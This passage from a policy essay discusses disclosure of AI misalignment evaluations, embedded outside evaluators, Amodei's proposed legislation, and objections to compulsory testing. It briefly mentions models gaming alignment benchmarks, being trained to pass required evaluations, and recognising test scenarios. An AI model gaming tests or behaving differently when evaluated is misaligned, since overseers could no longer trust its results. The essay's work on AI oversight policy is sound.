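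Some details have to stay private, since a published scenario may end up in the next model's training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. The disclosures it proposes include internal models' scores on misalignment tests. For an alignment evaluation, the public summary could give the model version, the date, and the numbers of scenarios, trials and failures. These figures seem unlikely to help a competitor build a better model, and without them readers cannot tell whether a developer ran 30 trials or 3,000.

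### Evaluators inside companies and Amodei's plan

Developers have begun to adopt some of these ideas voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After the summer's incidents, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fell short of employee-level access. Because the access was voluntary, OpenAI could decide how much to give.

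Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its AI agents and what it permits them to do, and test models for misalignment throughout development. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body and, if it failed to act, to the government.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making some of this law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

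The first three elements could produce new measurement, depending on how lawmakers write them. Amodei presents the plan as an early outline, and lawmakers could easily pass a law that has all five headings but sets no minimum number of trials. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of an earlier OpenAI proposal. It found that the proposal covered how federal law would override state law in much more detail than it covered the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions it depended on.

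Others question whether companies should shape these rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad, but it is a reason for lawmakers to have someone else write the test specifications.

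### Objections to a compulsory test

Specifying a test now could lock in a poor one. Cotra thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for much of the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that gathering more evidence matters more. This is a good argument against a pass mark, which would imply that a model with a low enough score was safe. The argument is weaker against a duty to run a test and publish the counts, because that would produce some of the evidence Cotra wants. Legislators could also leave the choice of tests to an agency that revises them every year, and require developers to run at least one test of their own design alongside the official one.

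Developers may also train their models to pass the required evaluations. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks. Training to a test can still improve behaviour beyond that test. Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for training methods that improved a model's scores on benchmarks for ten alignment failures, including deception. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer behavioural audits and in larger models. Chen and colleagues could establish this only because they had kept other tests back. An outside evaluator could do the same with secret scenarios and replace them regularly, but that would not help much if the model could recognise the new scenarios as tests too.

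The cost depends on the kind of test. If an automated trial cost $20, for example, 3,000 trials would cost $60,000. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's strictest duties. Embedded evaluators cost more because they take up senior staff's time and may slow other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce this burden. Small developers could still struggle, so a law might apply the full requirements only to the largest companies and provide shared test software for the rest.

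The most difficult objection is that mandatory disclosure could make developers less candid. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms may avoid tests whose bad results they would have to publish. A company's lawyers may also discourage staff from writing down concerns that could later appear in court. Developers could not skip a test that the rules specifically require, but they could respond by running fewer voluntary tests, which may be more imaginative.

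A law could reduce this risk by treating the two kinds of test differently. Developers would have to publish the counts from the compulsory test, but could report failures from their own extra tests to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could not fine them merely for finding a problem. The public would learn less about those failures, but developers would have less to lose by looking for them. The protection would have to exclude developers who hid a failure or left it unrepaired.
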